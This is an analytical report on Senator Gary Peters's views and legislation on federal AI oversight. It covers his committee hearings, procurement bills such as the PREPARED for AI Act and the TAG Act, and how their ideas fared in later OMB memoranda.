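# Gary Peters's stated positions on AI oversight, risk and regulation

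## Gary Peters's role in the Senate and his general view of AI

Gary Peters is a Democratic senator from Michigan who has helped write several of the laws on how federal agencies buy and use artificial intelligence. He served in the House of Representatives from 2009 to 2015 and has been in the Senate since. In 2021 he became chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee ("the committee"). When Republicans took the majority in January 2025, he became its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. He also sits on the Commerce Committee. He gave his farewell speech on 2 December 2026 and leaves the Senate in January 2027.

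In his farewell speech, Peters mostly defended compromise. "Finding compromise is not an act of betrayal," he told his colleagues, as quoted in WHMI's *Sen. Peters Delivers Farewell Address from U.S. Senate Floor*. His legislative record fits that view. According to Daily Press' *Sen. Gary Peters bids farewell to Senate* (2026), 19 of his stand-alone bills became law in 2021–2022 and 15 more in 2023–2024, and the nonpartisan Center for Effective Lawmaking ranked him the most effective member in each of the last three Congresses. The ranking measures success in moving bills through Congress, not what the laws achieve afterwards, which is the harder question for the AI laws.

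### What his committee can regulate

The committee oversees homeland security and federal agencies, including their workforce and purchasing. It can therefore write rules on how an agency buys an AI system, what training the agency's staff need, and whether the agency must tell people that software helped decide their benefit claims. It doesn't have comparable authority over companies that build chatbots and sell them to the public. Bills to regulate those companies usually go to the Commerce Committee, which covers consumer protection and technical standards, or to the Judiciary Committee, which covers copyright.

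The committee's remit largely explains why Peters's AI bills "focus exclusively on the federal government", in the words of a Politico profile, *One senator's big idea for AI* (Bordelon, 2023). That focus doesn't imply that Peters thinks companies need no rules. The remit is also not the whole explanation, since any senator can introduce a bill on any subject and have it sent to another committee. Peters did this with self-driving cars, a Commerce Committee matter, and the bill failed.

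The failed bill also led Peters to AI. He told Bordelon that the engineers he met while working on it called the self-driving car "the moonshot for artificial intelligence", and that he began thinking about the technology's other uses, from military to commercial. This was a natural route for a Michigan senator who had spent his first term in the House arguing for the 2009 rescue of Chrysler and General Motors.

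### The hearing of 8 March 2023

Peters gave the fullest account of his general view of AI at a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT (transcript in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He began with the benefits: new drugs, advanced manufacturing, better service from businesses and government, and vehicles that would make the roads safer.

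Peters spent much longer on the risks. He warned that AI models could discriminate by race, sex, age or disability in criminal justice, college admissions or home loans, and that the people affected might never learn AI was involved. Bad actors could use deepfakes, which are convincing forged audio and video, to spread panic. China could come to dominate the field, leaving Americans to buy tools from an adversary. Workers could lose their jobs, and Peters wanted the focus to be on AI that assists them. In 2026, the Detroit Regional Chamber reported that he and Michigan's other senator, Elissa Slotkin, were also worried about AI and social media algorithms deepening ideological divisions.

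In March 2023, Peters's main complaint was that often not even the engineers who design a model fully understand how it arrives at its outputs. He raised this with Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped draft the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Venkatasubramanian replied that people who do not know how an algorithm works also do not know when it fails. A faulty system for reading tissue scans could clear a patient who has cancer, or send a healthy one for harmful treatment, without anyone noticing the error.

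Peters asked whether bigger datasets would eliminate bias. Venkatasubramanian said no, because more data with the same slant makes the problem worse. He described a company that trained a hiring model on its own skewed history. The model then rejected candidates whose résumés hinted that they were women, for instance by naming Smith College. He recommended checking the data, the training process and the results in use, but acknowledged that some bias would remain even then.

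Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, cited MiDAS, the automated unemployment system in Peters's home state of Michigan. MiDAS wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's claims as fraudulent. The state garnished wages and took money from bank accounts, and some people went bankrupt. Michigan later paid victims millions of dollars. Givens blamed design errors in the system. MiDAS therefore doesn't illustrate the opacity problem well, since the trouble didn't come from a model too complex for its makers to understand. Testing before launch and a quick way to appeal would probably have helped more than understanding how a neural network works.

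The third witness, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described dangers on a larger scale, including new cyber weapons, mass disinformation and engineered pathogens. He suggested that Congress consider a regulatory framework for AI, that the government look at tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes, and that agencies include safety and security requirements in their purchases. On enforcement, Venkatasubramanian wanted the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to oversee companies, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the National AI Initiative Office to oversee federal agencies. This division is similar to the one in the committee's own powers.

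In his last question, Peters asked how likely artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like abilities in every area, was in the near future and what risks it would bring. He said he was asking because Congress had waited to see the harms of earlier technologies before regulating them, and he feared AI was moving too fast for that.

Givens and Venkatasubramanian both directed Peters's attention back to the present. "The new tech is like the old tech, just supercharged," Venkatasubramanian said, so rules written for today's harms would adjust as systems improved. Matheny said he did not know when more advanced systems would arrive, but he recommended steps to take regardless of the timing, including outside testing and control of the hardware supply chain.

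If Venkatasubramanian was right, a senator who works on biased benefit decisions is also preparing for more powerful systems. Matheny's testimony gives reason to doubt this. A pathogen designed with AI is a different kind of problem from an unfair hiring decision, and an appeals process for benefit claimants does nothing to stop one. Peters did not choose between the two views. In his closing remarks he mentioned both discrimination and new biological threats, but the AI laws he had passed by then dealt almost entirely with how government uses the technology.

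The hearing was also less bipartisan than his reputation suggests. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, standing in as ranking member, objected that Peters would not let the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video, and announced that Republicans would not attend. Peters replied that he had spent a month asking for a minority witness, that he had received the name at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the hearing, and that every witness had to appear in person. He offered Peterson a place at a later hearing. No Republican questioned the witnesses, so the broad agreement in the room is weak evidence of what Republicans on the committee would have accepted.

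### Innovation with guardrails

Peters closed the hearing by arguing that the United States can lead both in AI research and production and in responsible design, because the two "are not mutually exclusive". This argument underlies most of his AI work. He usually calls the rules and safeguards that responsible design requires "guardrails".

The witnesses argued for this better than Peters did. Givens pointed out that a bad tool hurts both the person it misjudges and the business or agency that bought it, which is left with a system that does not work and perhaps a lawsuit. Venkatasubramanian compared AI to drugs, cars and planes, which people benefit from while being protected against the worst failures. Matheny's argument was about competition with China, which accounts for about a quarter of world spending on research and development, as does the United States. Adding allies raises the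 American share to about 65 percent and leaves China's unchanged, and Matheny thought that shared commitments to privacy and the rule of law helped hold those partners together.

All this shows that safeguards and progress can go together, but it leaves open which should take priority when they conflict, and what to do when two safeguards conflict with each other. Security and transparency conflicted in this way at the hearing. Matheny urged caution about open-sourcing large language models (releasing them for anyone to use and modify) because people could misuse them. Senator Richard Blumenthal answered that open-sourcing was one way to get transparency. Peters, whose own chief concern was transparency, thanked them and called on the next senator.

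### The laws

Peters has mostly approached hard cases by starting with small ones. "You've got to start somewhere," he told Bordelon, who credited him with five AI laws. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reprinted the list in *ICYMI* (2023). The bill records show that he shared more of the work than the list implies.

Brian Schatz of Hawaii sponsored the AI in Government Act, and LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2019) lists Peters as one of several cosponsors. But Samp and Phillips (2019) report that the committee adopted a version based on text from Peters and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican. Portman sponsored the deepfake bill, and Peters was an original cosponsor, according to GovInfo's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019). Peters sponsored the training law, with Portman as cosponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Training Act* (2022). Peters also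 led the Advancing American AI Act, according to a release from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

| Law | Year | Effect | Peters's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act | 2020 | OMB must issue guidance on governing AI, and agencies must then write plans; the federal personnel office must identify the AI skills that government jobs need | Cosponsor; co-wrote the committee's text |
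| Deepfake Report Act | 2020, in the year-end defense bill | The Department of Homeland Security must report each year on deepfake technology | Original cosponsor |
| AI Scholarship-for-Service Act | 2022, in the CHIPS and Science Act | Sets up a recruitment pipeline for AI experts at all levels of government | Credited to him by Bordelon |
| AI Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act | 2022 | OMB must provide AI training for staff who buy and manage AI | Sponsor |
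| Advancing American AI Act | 2022, in the annual defense act | Gives OMB further direction on a government-wide AI framework | Leader, by the committee's account |

None of the five puts a direct duty on a company that sells AI to the public. Even within government, their effect has been slow and incomplete. In July 2023, more than two and a half years after the AI in Government Act became law, OMB was only starting on the guidance the act required, and Peters openly criticized the office for the delay. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) describes a complaint from the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, that the Advancing American AI Act and a later executive order by President Biden left broad exemptions for defense and intelligence agencies.

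### The AI Insight Forums

By mid-2023, the Senate's best-known work on AI was happening outside Peters's committee. In June, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, said committees had to remain the "key drivers" of AI policy but "hearings won't be enough", according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). Between 13 September and 6 December, he organized nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, which he co-hosted with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, work, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, extreme risks, and national security.

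Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer invited all 100 senators to the first forum and closed it to the public. More than 60 senators came to hear 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. When Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. Some later guests were more skeptical of regulation. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had just published a manifesto against AI regulation, and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Miller that existing laws already dealt with many of the concerns about AI in elections.

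Little is on record about Peters's own part. In July 2023 he told Bordelon that he and his staff were in regular contact with Schumer's group, and that Schumer was committed to passing Peters's government-focused bills during that Congress. He also said he did not know how Schumer had picked the three co-hosts. After the first forum he told Axios (2023) that one thing "clear in the presentations" was how quickly AI was moving, and that government would have to act "a whole lot faster" than it was used to. The remark strongly suggests that he attended the forum.

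Miller names senators seen at the second forum and at the fifth through ninth. They include Maggie Hassan and Alex Padilla, both members of Peters's committee, but not Peters. This is weak evidence that he stayed away, because the names for the second forum come from one reporter's sightings, and Miller names no senators beyond the hosts for the third and fourth. Peters had a way to reach the organizers and very probably attended once, but there is no sign that he set the agenda.

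At Peters's own hearings, witnesses testified under oath, senators questioned them, and the government published a transcript. Senators could not question the executives at Schumer's first forum, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted them to testify in open hearings instead, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023). Peters was already holding open hearings, though with less famous witnesses. In May he had told Elkind (2023), in *Senate committee plans series of hearings on AI threats, opportunities*, that he hoped to hold one every work period. The third, on government purchasing, took place the day after Schumer's first forum, and philosophers testified at a November hearing.

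The forums had some advantages over hearings. Only eight senators attended the March hearing, and no technology executive testified. Miller also found that the looser format let guests speak more freely than they would have at a hearing. Two of the hearing's witnesses, Givens and Venkatasubramanian, also spoke at the second forum. The forums did not write bills, and when the last one ended, Rounds told reporters it was "time for the committees to actually step in". Peters's committee had sent two AI bills to the Senate floor before the first forum met.

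## Rules for government first, as a model for industry

Peters's main idea about regulating AI is that Congress should start with the government's own AI and industry will follow. He devoted a hearing to this on 14 September 2023.

### From federal contracts to the wider market

Peters's argument starts with the federal government's size as a buyer. He told Roll Call in June 2024 that it buys more goods and services than anyone else in the world and is "perhaps the largest purchaser of AI in the United States". He told the September 2023 hearing that agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors (Peters, 2023, *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*).

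If a federal contract requires testing for bias or reporting failures, the vendor has to build both into its product, and Peters expects private customers to start wanting them too. He thought the government had an unusual opportunity because companies had not yet agreed on a standard way to evaluate AI risk.

Peters also sees government rules as a trial run for laws on business. In July 2023 he told Bordelon that they let Congress see how an idea works in practice and might later serve as a model for rules on companies. This differs from his argument about vendors, in which market pressure makes them change the products they sell to everyone without a new law for companies. A trial run only helps if someone measures the results and Congress then acts on them.

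When President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, Peters said it would build on his own laws for federal agencies and "help expand those standards to the private sector" (Office of Senator Gary Peters, *Peters Statement on President Biden's Executive Actions on Artificial Intelligence*). Roll Call noted that the order required AI companies to share safety data with the government. Because the order reached companies partly through this direct requirement, it is poor evidence that purchasing rules spread to the private sector by themselves.

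By June 2024, Peters was arguing that voluntary promises, such as those Google, OpenAI and others had made to the White House in 2023, were not enough. He said the government makes demands of its suppliers, just as private companies do. This argument about suppliers is probably the strongest part of his case, because it doesn't depend on any effect on the wider market. An agency that decides who gets benefits has good reason to insist on a tool that works, even if no other customer does.

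At the September hearing, Peters gave some reasons why buying AI needs more care than other purchases. Vendors might train commercial models on federal data. Many tools keep changing after the sale, so a test done at purchase soon goes out of date. Salespeople were also flooding agencies with demonstrations of "the next big thing".

### The PREPARED for AI Act

In June 2024, Peters and Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, put this argument into a bill. U.S. Congress' *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) sets out risk-based rules, which are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. Because the rules apply to uses rather than models, the same language model could face heavy requirements in an asylum office and very few in a mailroom.

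A use is high-risk if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people's rights, safety, or access to things like housing, credit, jobs and public services. Before buying AI for such a use, an agency would have to assess the risks and include contract terms requiring the vendor to provide documentation, allow ongoing testing and report failures. The vendor could not use government data to improve its commercial products, and would have to keep non-public government data separate from other data.

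The bill bans three uses by agencies outright:

- reading emotions from people's faces
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinion, and acting on the result
- scoring people's trustworthiness or social standing from their behavior, where this may lead to discrimination

The bill was also meant to speed up purchasing. An agency could run a three-phase competition in which companies show that their idea is viable, try it on a small scale, and only then receive the rest of a contract worth up to $25 million. A separate pilot program for research and prototypes limited each contract to $10 million. Both would expire after five years.

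The pilots account for most of the bill's estimated cost. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's official report on the bill, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024), includes a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $86 million over five years, with $77 million for the pilots and $9 million for new policies and reports. The estimate covers federal spending, not what vendors would spend to comply.

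### What changed by December 2024

Peters replaced the bill's whole text in committee on 31 July 2024 and reported the new version to the Senate on 16 December. It is narrower than the original and weaker in most respects.

| | June 2024 text | December 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Unacceptable, high, medium and low | High-risk or not |
| Agencies | Includes independent regulators | Leaves them out |
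| Vendor's documentation | For any AI where the agency thinks it necessary, including an estimate of energy use; more for medium and high risk | For high-risk uses only; adds the tool's known limitations |
| Stopping a tool | Agency has a right to suspend use if the risks become unacceptable | Agency "may consider" suspending use if risks outweigh benefits |
| Bans | The three named uses, plus anything an agency classes as unacceptable | The three named uses, with an exception for estimating age in child sexual abuse investigations |
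| Waivers of the pre-deployment rules | One year, renewable; must serve national security | One year, then comply or stop; wider grounds, but OMB reviews each one |

Removing the "unacceptable" class weakened the bill's limits on agencies. Under the June text, an agency that found a clear threat to rights or safety, and could not adequately reduce it, had to class the use as unacceptable, which banned it. The December text requires the agency to determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks. If they don't, the agency "may decide to reevaluate" the use, but the text does not order it to stop. The new waiver rule, however, is stricter than the old one, because an agency could no longer renew a waiver year after year.

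Narrowing the bill did not win over the committee's Republicans. The committee approved it 8 to 3, with all three Republicans present voting against it and the other four recording their opposition by proxy. The bill's Republican cosponsor, Tillis, was not on the committee.

The committee's report cites three cases of harm to show the need for the law. An addiction-risk model led to patients in severe pain not getting painkillers, a translation tool in an immigration court contributed to the denial of an Afghan refugee's asylum claim, and a mortgage-approval algorithm rejected applicants of color with backgrounds similar to those of successful white applicants. Only the translation tool is a clear case of a federal agency using bad AI. The addiction model was used in several states, and the mortgage algorithm belonged to government-sponsored entities, whose federal regulator could not see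 how it scored people. The bill would probably have done little about either unless its standards had spread as Peters hopes.

### Buying a tool that screens benefit claims

Under the December text, a federal agency could not buy any AI until it had a chief AI officer. The large agencies would also first need a governance board under their deputy head. These requirements would apply, for example, to an agency that wanted software to score disability claims and flag those it should reject.

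The chief AI officer would then decide whether the use is high-risk. If staff normally reject the claims that the tool flags, its output is a principal basis for denying a public service, so the use is clearly high-risk. But the vendor might argue that the tool only helps caseworkers, who make the decision themselves. The June text covered outputs "presumed to serve as a principal basis" for a decision. The December text dropped the presumption, which probably makes the vendor's argument easier to accept. The officer's decision matters a great deal because most of the safeguards apply only to high-risk uses.

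A contract for a high-risk use must include the terms on data, testing and failures. The vendor has to describe the kinds of data it trained the tool on, how it evaluated the tool, and the tool's known limitations. The agency then tests the software in real conditions, decides when a human must be involved, and writes a plain-language notice about AI's role in the decision. It also trains caseworkers to recognize when to override the score. Finally, it weighs the benefits against the risks.

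Suppose that six months later the tool starts rejecting eligible people with unusual work histories. A wrongful denial of benefits counts as an "adverse outcome". The agency or the vendor, whichever notices first, must promptly tell the other. The vendor must explain the cause and hand over the relevant data, and other agencies should be told as appropriate. The agency must decide whether to continue, pause or stop using the tool.

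These steps would probably have caught the errors in a system like MiDAS, before launch or soon after. They would do less for a claimant who had already lost money. The bill calls for staff who can review and correct wrong decisions, but the detailed appeals process was in another Peters bill, the Transparent Automated Governance Act.

### Chief AI officers and the fate of both bills

The idea of a chief AI officer came from an earlier bill, which Peters introduced with John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, in July 2023. U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2023) would require every agency to have such an officer and write an AI strategy. It would also create an interagency council where the officers could share information, and require large agencies to set up governance boards. The officer's duties included both promoting AI and managing its risks. This lets someone senior see both sides, but the official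 who wants a project to succeed may also be the one who should stop it.

Three months later, Biden's executive order created the officers and the council, so the bill's main remaining purpose was to make them permanent. In June 2024, Democrat Gerry Connolly and Republican Andrew Garbarino introduced a House version that would have put parts of OMB's guidance into law, according to Government Executive's *Senate bill mandating agency chief AI officers gets House companion* (2024).

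Neither Senate bill got past the Senate's calendar. The last action on the AI LEAD Act was in September 2024, according to Congress Docket's *AI LEAD Act* (2023), and the last on the PREPARED for AI Act was the committee's report that December, according to Congress Docket's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024). Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Peters does not appear to have reintroduced either bill. In April 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte partly revived the AI LEAD Act in the House as part of a package of more than 20 AI proposals. U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) has a subtitle called "AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment", the full name of Peters's bill, with sections on the council, the officers and coordination within agencies. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows the bill still in House committees.

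In September 2025, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced a separate bill also called the AI LEAD Act, short for "Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development". It would class AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could sue, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). The bill would apply directly to companies and does not address how agencies are run.

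### What survives in OMB's 2025 memoranda

In April 2025, the Trump administration's OMB replaced the Biden administration's AI memoranda with two of its own, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The new memoranda kept much of what Peters had proposed. Agencies must still have chief AI officers, and the governance boards and the council remain, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

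M-25-21 has special rules for "high-impact" AI, which ML Strategies describes as AI whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, privacy, health and safety, or access to education, housing, credit and employment, among other things. This definition is close to the high-risk test in the PREPARED for AI Act. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deploying it and assess its likely impact. They must also provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and pause or stop any AI that doesn't meet the requirements, as the National Law Review explains. The memorandum is firmer about stopping a tool than Peters's December text is.

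M-25-22 covers performance monitoring, intellectual property and protection against dependence on one vendor, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It cites Peters's Advancing American AI Act of 2022. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also cites the act. The guidance explains how agencies should compile their inventories of AI uses and requires a separate entry for each high-impact use.

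The 2022 law is the most likely to have shaped these documents. The two failed bills are harder to credit because they shared so much with guidance OMB had already written under Biden. Some of Peters's ideas also seem to have been dropped, including the bans on emotion reading and social scoring. The emphasis is different too. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* points to faster adoption, less bureaucracy, waivers for high-impact uses and a strong preference for American-made AI.

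Mintz's *Senators Introduce Bill for AI Procurement and Use by Federal Agencies* (2024) warned that any future administration could change or repeal OMB's policies, and a new administration did so ten months later. This supports Peters's view that the safeguards belong in law. But most of them survived the change of president, which suggests that they were less fragile and less partisan than the committee vote implied.

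### Delay, complexity and expertise

Passing a law does not guarantee speed either. OMB was late in carrying out the AI in Government Act of 2020. "We can't be operating at the normal speed that we're used to," Peters told Bordelon, and he said he was prepared to summon agency leaders before his committee. The final guidance came out in March 2024, more than three years after the law and 16 months after ChatGPT. At the September 2023 hearing, witnesses also urged quick implementation of his training law for purchasing staff, then about a year old. Such delays are a serious problem if Congress is to test rules for industry on government first, because the results may apply to technology that companies no longer sell.

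Peters's bill would also have been slow to implement. The council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, would have had 15 months to update it. The Congressional Budget Office expected agencies to need two years before they could sign contracts under the pilot programs.

Christopher Padilla of IBM praised Peters for taking on procurement but told Bordelon that the regulations were like "layers and layers and layers of an onion" and very hard to reform. The PREPARED for AI Act would have simplified the rules slightly through its pilots, while adding new ones for high-risk AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has found that AI guidance on top of the existing rules is already hard for agencies and vendors to follow, especially on the stage at which to assess risk. A company with a large compliance department can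 cope with this better than a start-up can. Peters seems to have recognized the problem, as his July 2024 amendment added procedures to protect competition for small businesses and a study of the bill's effects on them.

Some other senators wanted a single new body to oversee advanced AI, but Peters left assessments to each agency, so each would need its own experts. His committee's report says that many agencies buy AI from outside because they lack technical capacity, and then rely on systems they do not understand. These same agencies would have had to judge whether a vendor's documentation was good enough.

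Givens, who supported the bill, told Roll Call that agencies could adapt templates from OMB and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office. Templates would help with contract language, but less with deciding whether a fraud score is accurate enough to use on disabled claimants, which takes knowledge of both the software and the claimants. A benefits agency at least knows its claimants, while a new central regulator might know neither at first. Peters's choice is defensible, but only if agencies hire the people to make it work. As an outside check, the bill would have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, report each year on whether they were classifying their AI correctly.

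### Has federal purchasing changed commercial AI?

There is little evidence that rules for government use of AI have become a model for industry. Supporters mostly offer predictions. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor who advised the White House on AI, told Bordelon that the government's standard "will have a pronounced impact on responsible AI innovation". Givens said that government leadership "can send an important signal to the private sector". IBM said in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill* that federal purchasing power "can set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI". IBM's support shows that one large vendor thought it could accept the terms, but none of these supporters pointed to a commercial AI product that had changed because of a federal contract.

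Peters's claim has never been properly tested. The PREPARED for AI Act did not become law. The Biden administration's purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, lasted less than a year, and AGORA's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* records its replacement. The lack of evidence for the claim is therefore not strong evidence that Peters is wrong.

His figures don't settle the matter either, because the government can be the largest single buyer and still have a small share of the market. The Center for Democracy and Technology counted more than $2 billion in federal contracts in 2022 with companies whose services use AI tools, and Roll Call reported the center's finding that federal AI spending had grown by about 250 percent since 2017. That is enough money that a company making software for screening benefit claims would probably redesign its product to suit the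 government, but a company selling a general-purpose chatbot worldwide has much less reason to.

A vendor that accepts the government's terms may not extend them to other customers. It could build a separate federal version, and Peters's requirement to isolate government data would encourage this. Documentation and test results are more likely to spread, since a company that has already paid to produce them can share them with other customers at almost no cost. If federal purchasing does change commercial AI, the first sign will probably be vendors giving commercial customers these documents and results.

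A president can use federal contracts to encourage companies to test for bias, but could also use them to promote goals Peters would not choose. The 2025 memoranda already put more weight on speed and on buying American. Putting the safeguards into law would limit this discretion, but Peters could not get his bill to a vote in the Senate while his own party controlled it.

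## Civil rights, privacy and work

Purchasing rules protect the public indirectly, by making agencies and vendors more careful. Peters has also tried to give people rights of their own when software helps decide their case. He argued for this on 16 May 2023 at a hearing on AI in government, the second in his series.

### How Peters thinks AI harms people

In his opening statement, Peters cited a study of an algorithm that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to choose whom to audit. The algorithm was wrongly more likely to pick Black taxpayers than white ones. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary of the hearing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, puts the audit rate for Black taxpayers at five times the rate for other races. Peters blamed the agency as well as the algorithm, because the government had neither the data nor the training to notice the problem.

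He was also concerned about decisions that nobody can explain. He said at least a dozen states had used algorithms to decide who qualified for disability benefits, and thousands of people had lost help that let them live independently. They had little chance to find out why or how to appeal. Peters connected this to his complaint in March that engineers often don't understand their own systems.

On privacy, Peters argued that existing laws were written without anticipating how much data AI systems can collect, and that agencies might leak the data or use it in ways nobody intended. Sawlani, writing for a software trade association, reports that Peters and two witnesses, Taka Ariga of the Government Accountability Office and Daniel Ho of Stanford, agreed on the need for a federal privacy law. Peters's own AI bills are narrower and deal with what agencies and their vendors may do with government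 data.

Peters talked about surveillance mainly at a November 2023 hearing, where he warned that new tools could target vulnerable communities and that facial recognition could endanger the right to due process. Rand Paul of Kentucky, then the committee's ranking member, had warned that May that the government would use AI to watch people and censor speech, and he called it "a mistake to concentrate on the technology and not the concentration of power", as Gibson Dunn reported. Most of Peters's examples involve tools that make mistakes. A facial recognition system that worked equally well on everyone would address the complaint about bias, but it would probably worry Paul more.

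### The Idaho Medicaid case

The most detailed example in May came from *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023), by a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho. It described how Idaho set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes. Assessors questioned each person once a year and entered the results into a system that produced a maximum budget. In 2012 many budgets suddenly fell. One man's dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's own assessor noted that he would lose skills and independence if his services were reduced. When Eppink asked how the state had calculated the figures, its lawyers replied that the system was a trade secret.

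Thirteen people sued, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to hand over the system. It was a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet with formulas in hidden cells. State staff had brainstormed the questions for one of the two assessments and never validated them. More than two-thirds of the records behind the formulas were wrong, incomplete, implausible or inconsistent with the agency's systems. Each official who testified said that someone else could explain the cuts, and the lawyers were eventually referred back to people they had already questioned.

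The court ruled the system unconstitutional in 2016, but when Eppink testified seven years later, the two sides were still disputing its replacement. His team had spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of legal work just to win the ruling and reach a settlement.

As with Michigan's MiDAS system, careless work caused the trouble, not a model too complex to understand. This strengthens the case for disclosure, since the state could have published its formulas at almost no cost. But the families also needed a statistician to find the errors, so disclosure alone would not have been enough.

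### The Transparent Automated Governance Act

Three weeks after the hearing, Peters introduced the *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023), or TAG Act, with Republicans Mike Braun of Indiana and James Lankford of Oklahoma. The bill would have OMB write guidance requiring federal agencies to tell people about automated systems and let them appeal.

Most of the duties depend on whether an agency is making a "critical decision", meaning a determination about the status, rights, property or wellbeing of particular people or groups. It can be as simple as a score. The outcome must be likely to differ between people or groups, and must meaningfully affect the availability, cost or terms of education, jobs, utilities, transport, public assistance, financial services, asylum and immigration services, healthcare or housing. OMB could add other services and opportunities that significantly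 affect someone's life.

The definition of an automated system is broad enough to include a spreadsheet like Idaho's. The system must determine or "substantially influence" the outcome, so an agency could not avoid the rules just by having a caseworker sign the letter. However, OMB could exempt systems from the act by listing them.

### A refused claim under the act

Suppose a woman applies to a federal agency for a disability benefit. An online assistant collects her work history and passes it to software that scores her claim. Since the assistant contributes to a critical decision, the agency must tell her in plain language, by the time she starts using it, that she is dealing with an automated system. The agency would not have to give this notice for an assistant that only gave out office hours.

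Suppose software gives a claimant a low score and a caseworker refuses her claim. Peters's transparency bill would require the agency to tell her, by the time it issues the refusal, that it used an automated system to make the decision. The bill left the notice's contents to the Office of Management and Budget. Peters said the bill would help people "get answers about why these systems are making certain decisions", according to his office's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Require Transparency*, but it did not explicitly require the agency to give her the score or the reasons for it.

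She can then appeal if the use of the system directly harmed her. She suspects it misread a gap in her work history, but this will be hard to show if she doesn't know what went into the score. The agency should also offer a new review by someone who works for the agency or on its behalf and is independent of the automated process. The text calls for this review only "as appropriate", which is weaker than the promise in Peters's press release that the appeals process would ensure human review. The bill sets no deadline for the reviewer.

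The agency must also keep records of problems with the system and make them available to Congress and the Government Accountability Office. If the software rejects many people with similar gaps, the records could show the pattern even though each claimant sees only their own refusal.

OMB would have had 270 days to issue the guidance, and agencies would have had another 270 to carry it out. Agencies would have had to do so only as far as they could without writing new regulations. This exception could have mattered a great deal, because agencies often set out their appeal procedures in regulations.

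The bill also fits Peters's own examples poorly. Its duties fall on federal agencies, so it probably wouldn't cover a state Medicaid office like Idaho's, even though its list includes federally funded state benefits. Tax audits are not on the list. The example that fits best comes from the official report on the bill, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023). Customs and Border Protection required migrants at the Mexican border to use a facial recognition app to apply for asylum, and the app failed to register many people with darker skin. The bill would have entitled the migrants to a notice, but someone the app never registers may not receive any decision to appeal.

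### What became of the bill

The committee approved the TAG Act 10 to 1 on 14 June 2023, a week after Peters introduced it, with four Republicans in favor and only Paul opposed. It had much broader support than the PREPARED for AI Act did a year later, perhaps because the TAG Act put no direct duties on vendors and seemed inexpensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000, but it assumed that existing orders and memoranda would already meet most of the requirements, so the estimate is little help in judging what human reviews cost.

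The bill reached the Senate calendar on 22 August 2023, the last action listed in ProPublica's *S.1865*. In December, Louisiana Republican Clay Higgins introduced a House version with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, according to Government Executive's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose public-impacting AI uses* (2024). The Lobby's *TAG Act* lists no action on the House version after its referral to committee. Both versions expired in January 2025. The nearest surviving equivalent is the appeals requirement in OMB's 2025 memorandum on AI use.

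### Is human review enough?

Idaho already had human review. State workers raised more than 60 percent of the automated budgets they reviewed, Eppink told the committee. The court still found the system unconstitutional, partly because the reviewers had no written criteria for raising a budget and many people needed a skilled advocate to get through the appeal. The process did not help people who accepted a bad budget.

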